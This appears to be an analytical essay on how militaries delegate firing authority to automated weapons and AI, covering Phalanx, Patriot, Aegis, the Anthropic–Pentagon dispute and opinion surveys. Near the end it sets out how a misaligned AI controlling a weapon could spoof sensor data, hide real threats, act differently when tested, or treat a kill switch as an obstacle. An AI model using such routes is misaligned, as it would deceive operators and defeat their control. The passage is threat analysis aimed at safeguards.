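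If Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic held, it is not obvious why it would have been reliable enough for missile defense. The best answer is probably that missile defense targets objects, in an emergency where many people may die if the system waits. That makes Claude's error rate more acceptable but does not reduce it. Militaries have justified automatic fire on the same grounds since Phalanx.

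The talks failed in late February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sued. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The final order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

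At the end of August, observers expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's ruling concerned retaliation and did not settle whether AI may control weapons, or whether a supplier can enforce limits on a military customer that is free to choose another supplier.

### From written rules to learned models

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have relied on criteria that people wrote down, whereas a learned model gets its criteria from examples. Developers give it many labeled images or radar tracks, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In one of the simplest versions, the model calculates

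p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

where each x is a measurement, such as speed, each w is the weight it gets, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the object is a drone. With four measurements, an engineer could read the weights and see that speed counts for a lot. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 measurements, and practical models pass them through many layers with millions of weights. Nobody can translate those into a short list of rules.

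Militaries accept this because some distinctions are very hard to write as rules. A speed threshold separates a missile from a bird, but a small drone can fly at a bird's speed and height. A model trained on thousands of pictures of drones and birds may tell them apart better than any rule an engineer could write.

An image classifier is harder to test than a fixed rule. For a rule with six conditions, like the hypothetical Aegis one, a tester can check tracks just inside and outside each limit. A classifier has no such list of limits, so testers have to estimate its error rate from samples. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that it mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 100,000 for a drone, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error.

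Even that result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar type of drone can change the error rate, and an enemy will look for conditions that raise it. Developers can retrain the model on the new cases, but this may change its outputs on old ones, so they have to repeat the tests.

Written rules can also fail, as Patriot's did when it shot down the British Tornado, but the inquiry into that accident could identify which criteria to tighten. If a learned model caused a similar accident, investigators could replay the recorded data and confirm the mistake but might not find a criterion to correct.

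The crew also knows less about what the weapon will fire at. An Aegis captain can read each doctrine statement, even if the combined effect of many is hard to foresee. The crew of an AI turret may be able to set where and when it fires and how high p must be, but cannot look up what the software treats as a drone. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would spare more birds and friendly aircraft but let more drones through. It would do less to prevent mistaken fire at unfamiliar objects, because a model can be very confident and still be wrong.

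Written limits can keep some of these errors from leading to a shot. A turret might fire only at objects that the model labels as drones and that are flying below a certain height in a sector closed to friendly aircraft. If the model mistakes an airliner at 9,000 m for a drone, the height limit still stops the shot. C-RAM's restrictions on targets and airspace work in a similar way.

### What is connected to a weapon

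Unlike image classifiers, language models such as Claude generate text, so they can summarize reports, suggest targets or draft a plan. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. Distinguishing decoys is mainly a task for models trained on sensor data, and Michael hasn't publicly explained what part a language model would play in a 90-second engagement.

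| System | Status | What the software does | What a person approves | Connected to weapons release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian AI turrets | In combat | Finds and tracks drones, and aims | Unclear | Yes |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | In combat trials by June 2026 | Most of the interception | Unclear | Yes |
| Phalanx against drones | In service, with written rules | Tracks, and recommends firing | Each shot at a slow aircraft | Yes, after approval |
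| Golden Dome's space interceptors | Prototypes planned by 2028 | Not settled | Each shot in peacetime, by Guetlein's account | Not yet |
| Claude in the Iran war | In use in March 2026 | Helps people identify possible targets | Use of the suggestions | No public evidence |

Fortune reported in March that the American military was still using Anthropic's AI in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly. Software in that role can influence what people attack even though it cannot fire. An officer who has little time to check a suggested target is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that saw a missile symbol on its screen in 2003.

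## What these cases predict about wider military delegation to AI

Militaries let Phalanx, C-RAM, Aegis and Patriot fire automatically under broadly similar conditions. The table scores each system on six of them.

| Condition | Phalanx | C-RAM | Aegis in auto-special | Patriot in automatic mode, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to decide | Yes | Yes | Yes, against sea-skimming missiles | Yes, against ballistic missiles |
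| Only incoming objects as targets | Yes | Yes | Partly, because it depends on the crew's rule | Partly, because the software mistook jets for missiles |
| Bounded area | Yes, within about 1.5 km | Yes, around a base | Partly, because the crew's rule sets the area | Partly, in airspace full of friendly aircraft |
| Criteria written by people | Yes | Yes | Yes, largely by the ship's crew | Yes, largely by the designers |
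| A working veto | Partly, too slow for the first burst | Partly, with only seconds to use it | Yes, even after launch | Partly, because crews had learned not to doubt the computer |
| A named responsible officer | Yes, the captain | Yes, under general Army rules | Yes, the captain | Partly, because the Army and Air Force shared authority |

Patriot scores lowest and is the only one of the four known to have killed a friendly airman by firing automatically in combat. Phalanx scores well but has killed people in exercises, including an officer aboard USS Iwo Jima in 1989 and all four people in a Taiwanese target-towing jet in 1994. The list lacks a condition that mattered in most of these accidents: nothing friendly should be in the line of fire or able to meet the criteria for firing.

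The table can't show that these conditions are why militaries permitted automatic firing, because most of them are inherent in missile defense. Weapons outside air defense are a better test.

### The case that delegation stays confined

American officials have repeatedly refused automatic fire when some of the conditions were missing, which is the best reason to expect it to stay confined. They never fielded LOCAAS, a small missile that searched a wide area for launchers. The Navy requires approval before Phalanx fires at boats or slow aircraft, although the same gun fires automatically at missiles.

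Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) found that existing autonomous weapons were generally supervised systems that protected vehicles and bases. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon once said it had not required any program to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

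Some people who favor more military AI would set even tighter limits on delegation. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose giving AI more freedom to gather and classify information while requiring immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. They accept the resulting delay, and their essay makes no exception for air defense, where that delay could lead to the loss of a ship.

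CAPTOR, the deep-water mine that waited for submarines without supervision, is an early counterexample, because nobody had to decide within seconds.

Ukraine provides a more recent example. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian attack drones can continue to a target after jamming cuts their radio link in the last kilometer. They may choose from a stored library of permitted targets. These drones attack targets rather than intercept incoming objects, and nobody can veto the strike once the link is gone. Ukraine needs this autonomy because of jamming, not because of missile flight times.

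There may be other cases. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) writes that militaries have used fully autonomous weapons in Gaza, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. But as with Patriot, a weapon's ability to attack by itself does not show that it did so. The prediction that delegation will stay confined therefore fits most American practice so far, but it is a poor forecast for an army that is short of soldiers and can't rely on its radios.

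### Success, necessity and spread

A rival forecast is that automatic fire spreads because each success makes people trust it more and each exception makes the next one seem normal. Patriot's history after 1991 best supports this forecast. Hawley describes how the Army's pride in the system turned into complacency. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

But in 2003 orders still limited automatic fire to ballistic missiles. Success seems to have weakened supervision more than it expanded the list of permitted targets. That is also dangerous, because supervisors can become less able to enforce the written rules even when the rules stay the same.

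The Pentagon broadened its written exemption for air defense between 2012 and 2023, which fits Bode and Watts's argument that practice gradually becomes the standard. The revision also suited networked air defense, so trust gained from experience with earlier systems may not have been the main reason for it.

Militaries could adopt automatic fire to keep up with faster rivals, even if nobody trusts it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre recalled Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond if a rival hands decisions to machines that decide badly but faster. Scharre expects the small part of warfare that machines now run to grow over several decades. He compares it to stock trading, where algorithms react in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can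 impose a similar pause on armies at war.

Scharre also supplied some of the best evidence against rapid spread when he said that militaries have had automatic modes for decades but haven't used them widely in conflicts. Militaries can also take back authority they have delegated, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003.

In a simple model with invented numbers, the growth of permitted uses depends on how often serious accidents occur relative to revisions of the rules. Each revision widens the permitted uses by 20 percent, and each serious accident leads commanders to halve them. Ten revisions without an accident widen the uses about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), while one accident for every four revisions almost cancels the growth (1.2⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.04).

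Delegation should grow fastest where mistakes rarely cause a scandal, as in defense against small drones. A gun that shoots down a bird or a friendly drone by mistake wastes money but kills no one, so commanders have little reason to restrict it. Delegation should grow more slowly in defense against crewed aircraft, where a mistake can kill the crew.

### Careful and careless services

The outcome may also depend mainly on who operates the weapon. Aegis and Patriot had similar automatic functions, but the Navy had more people check each track and let captains write their own rules. Hawley draws on research into "high-reliability organizations", such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, which keep accidents rare in complex and unpredictable work by constantly looking for small errors. He wrote in 2017 that the Army's Patriot units had never met that standard.

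However, Navy crews normally keep the automatic firing rules off, so the Navy's record is mostly evidence that a careful service seldom delegates, not that it delegates safely. The Navy's Phalanx guns also hit USS Iwo Jima and USS Missouri, and the crew of its cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

Care can also be hard to maintain. Hawley notes that several high-reliability organizations had to build distinct subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent service. Even in the Navy, which Scharre holds up as careful, people can use the history of Aegis and Patriot to support wider delegation. Montgomery, a Navy commander, used it to argue for greater trust in AI weapons, reasoning that officials overestimate both the time available and the quality of human judgment.

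Political leaders can change a military's procedures faster than its culture. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

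Who bears the risk may matter more than a general habit of caution. When the Air Force restricted the Patriot batteries, its own pilots were at risk from them. A service whose mistakes would mainly harm foreign civilians has a weaker incentive to act that quickly.

### What officers and the public accept

Surveys suggest that people accept autonomous weapons somewhat more readily for defense, but many of the questions mix defense with other factors. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of polls, describes a 2015 American experiment. Support was 61 percent when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they were offensive and no more effective. The 20-point gap therefore reflects both purpose and performance.

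The review also cites a poll in which 85 percent said autonomous weapons should not be used for offense. The figure appears to come from the Open Roboethics Institute (2015), whose online survey had about 1,000 respondents, a fifth of them American. The poll shows strong opposition to offensive use but doesn't measure support for automatic defense.

Researchers disagree about whether experiments that describe autonomous weapons favorably are a fair way to measure opinion. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (Carpenter, 2013) found broad opposition, highest among active-duty troops. Carpenter later objected that experiments with favorable scenarios were biased toward the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that governments will also present these weapons favorably, so it is useful to know how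 far opinion moves. But Horowitz had not tested a scenario in which the weapons performed worse than existing ones.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, in which 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7 in January 2026. A "defense system" that automatically finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The word "defense" may have raised its ratings, but destroying units on a battlefield is a much broader task than stopping missiles, so people might be more accepting of a system like C-RAM.

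Opposition looked much stronger in a December 2020 poll, in which 62 percent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong*, 2021). A campaign for a ban commissioned that poll, and the question was different, so the two results don't establish that opinion has softened.

People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more likely to support its military use, which surprised Jungherr and colleagues. One possible explanation is that people who fear powerful AI also fear facing an enemy that has it. If so, warnings about dangerous AI could increase support for military delegation.

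The public also cares about results. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that many Americans hold moral convictions about autonomous weapons, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially whether civilians are protected. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

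The evidence from American officers is more limited. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military draws its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.66 for systems used for protection and 0.68 for those used for intelligence. Trust was about 0.05 higher for protection than for strikes, but this difference was only weakly significant. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, about twice as much.

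Lushenko's survey treated protection as a non-lethal use of AI, so it doesn't show whether officers would trust AI to shoot down missiles. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* surveyed almost 500 cadets, who trusted AI more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission, so the caution of today's senior officers may not last.

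Distrust may not stop an officer from using a weapon. Lushenko warned in 2023 that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. Officers' opinions therefore do little to limit automatic defense and somewhat more to limit autonomous attack.

### What a misaligned system could do with authority to fire

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend. The software in these four systems can malfunction, but it has no aims, so none of them is misaligned. We can still ask what a misaligned AI could do if it controlled one of these weapons.

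An AI controlling a C-RAM gun could do little with it, because the gun reaches a few kilometers at most and runs out of ammunition after about 20 seconds of firing. Soldiers have to reload and move the gun, and they can cut its power. An Aegis ship's missiles reach much farther, but the crew can break the firing circuit with a physical key, whatever the software does.

Fixed criteria would also limit the AI if it did not control the data they are applied to. Suppose a written rule allows fire only at objects below 300 m. If the AI also processes the radar signals, it could report an airliner at 9,000 m as a missile at 100 m, and the rule would allow it to fire. Checking the altitude with a separate radar that runs different software would make this much harder.

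A misaligned system could also do harm by not firing. Supervisors watch mainly for mistaken shots, and if the computer drops a real missile from the display, they may not notice until it hits. The Aegis key can prevent a launch but cannot cause one. A crew can easily revoke permission to fire, but that doesn't help if they depend on the computer to detect the attack.

The danger grows when many units share the same AI. Suppose each of the Army's 15 active Patriot battalions has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure on a given night. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more battalions fail together is about 1 in 120,000. If one flaw in shared software causes them, there is a 2 percent chance that all 15 fail together. A misaligned AI could be worse than an ordinary flaw because it might choose when to fail.

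An AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently in war. Testers can infer a low error rate from many successful trials only if the system behaves the same way in both settings, so no number of successful trials would establish a low error rate in war for such a system.

Even so, air defense weapons are a poor means of taking power. They can destroy aircraft and missiles, and a coordinated failure could decide a battle, but they can't hold territory or compel people to obey. An AI that controlled attack drones, supply systems and communications would have far more leverage. The risk of takeover therefore depends mainly on whether militaries extend standing engagement authority to offensive weapons and connect those weapons to the same AI.

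### Writers on AI takeover and their critics

Several writers expect that to happen gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that people could lose control through a series of small decisions that each save time or money. Once AI sets the pace of operations, a military needs more AI to keep up, and removing it would endanger the country. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions that then become too fast or complex to oversee. It distinguishes this from "active" loss of control, in which the AI undermines its overseers.

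A saturation raid under an automatic mode is a small, temporary version of the passive kind. Patriot after 1991 also fits the story of small decisions, since nobody ordered the Army to stop supervising the computer properly. But the Air Force reversed course in 2003. This turned out to carry little risk because there were no more incoming missiles for Patriot to stop. Nobody has yet shown that a military would withdraw automatic fire while still depending on it for survival.

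Others describe the pressure to delegate as nearly irresistible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders "will inevitably conclude" that faster and cheaper AI should replace human operators. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects that advanced AI will enter military systems within a few years and that promises to keep a human in the loop will lapse. The refusal to field LOCAAS and the restrictions on Patriot show that commanders don't always conclude that machines should replace operators. But those machines were worse than people at some of the work, so these cases are weaker evidence of how commanders would treat AI that outperforms people.

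War may also make militaries less careful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that smaller wars make militaries more likely to deploy misaligned AI and give it dangerous capabilities, in conditions that make problems hard to detect. It acknowledges that this claim has less evidence behind it than its claims about escalation between great powers. Ukraine's AI turrets are an example of rapid wartime deployment, but they are not evidence that the AI is misaligned.

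Horowitz doubts that a drone swarm would go rogue. He told Schneider that militaries are fairly conservative about weapons because their own people die when weapons fail, and that an accountable person would still have to activate the swarm. He worries more that senior leaders will trust AI advice too much, since they may not be subject to the training and procedures that constrain soldiers in the field.

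The first half of this argument is too optimistic about incentives, because Patriot's crews and commanders also had strong reasons to want the system to work. The second half is convincing, and it also applies to AI takeover. A misaligned AI that advises commanders would not need authority to fire, because people would carry out its plans. It could also influence many kinds of operation, whereas a Phalanx gun can only shoot at what comes near it.

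Critics also question whether a race forces militaries to delegate to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) agrees that bringing AI into decisions about war is dangerous, but suggests that the companies selling these tools may have exaggerated the threats used to justify it. This criticism applies less well to air defense, where anyone can calculate how little time a missile leaves to respond, than to claims that ground combat or war planning needs the same speed.

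Nuclear weapons may remain an exception. In *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Scientific American that governments are less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. People who argue for caution usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false because he doubted the new satellite system and thought a real attack would be larger. The Patriot battery that held its fire in April 2003 is a much smaller example of human judgment as a safeguard.

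### Where the analogy breaks

The evidence comes from four systems that aren't fully independent. C-RAM is a land-based version of Phalanx, and Patriot's automatic logic came from an earlier American system. Nearly all the detailed accounts are American, although Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the 1980s. Countries with less public inquiry into accidents may have had failures unknown to outsiders.

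Secrecy also hides how often crews have used the automatic modes. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its directive to specific weapons.

The most important difference is that these machines had no aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that sufficiently advanced AI might treat a kill switch as an obstacle and get around it. Phalanx has no aims that would lead it to do this, so forty years of working off-switches are almost no evidence about whether people could switch off an AI that resisted.

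The record of human supervision applies better to military AI. Patriot repeatedly displayed false missiles to its crews, and crews still fired at one. Supervisors who miss errors that are in plain view are unlikely to do better with a machine that hides its errors, unless they can check it with independent sensors or other software.

### Four predictions

These forecasts follow from the cases, and later events could refute each of them.

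1. **The exemption will survive.** The next public version of the Pentagon's directive will keep the exemption for local air defense or widen it. A version that requires senior approval for such weapons, or drops the 2023 additions on networked defense and uncrewed vehicles, would refute this. Officials may also rely on waivers, which should now leave more of a trail: according to AGORA, Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver to its defense committees within 30 days.

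2. **Small drones will come first.** By the end of 2030, the Pentagon will acknowledge that an American weapon fires at small, slow drones without approval for each shot. It will do so before it acknowledges a weapon that selects people or crewed vehicles in the same way. The prediction fails if the order is reversed, or if the Pentagon has acknowledged neither by then.

3. **Commanders will restrict an automatic mode after it kills their own side, if they can afford to.** If an American automatic mode shoots down a friendly crewed aircraft before 2032, commanders will restrict that mode within a month, provided that enemy missile attacks have stopped or become rare. Leaving the permission unchanged in those circumstances would refute this. If attacks continue, they will more likely keep the mode and adjust its criteria.

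4. **The first serious case of misaligned military AI will not involve an automatic air defense weapon.** The first publicly confirmed case in which an AI system in military use deliberately deceives its operators or evades their controls will involve analysis, planning or computer networks. Those jobs give an AI more freedom than a gun with a fixed list of targets. A first case aboard a weapon with standing engagement authority would refute this, and would mean that the physical limits of such weapons offer less protection than they appear to.
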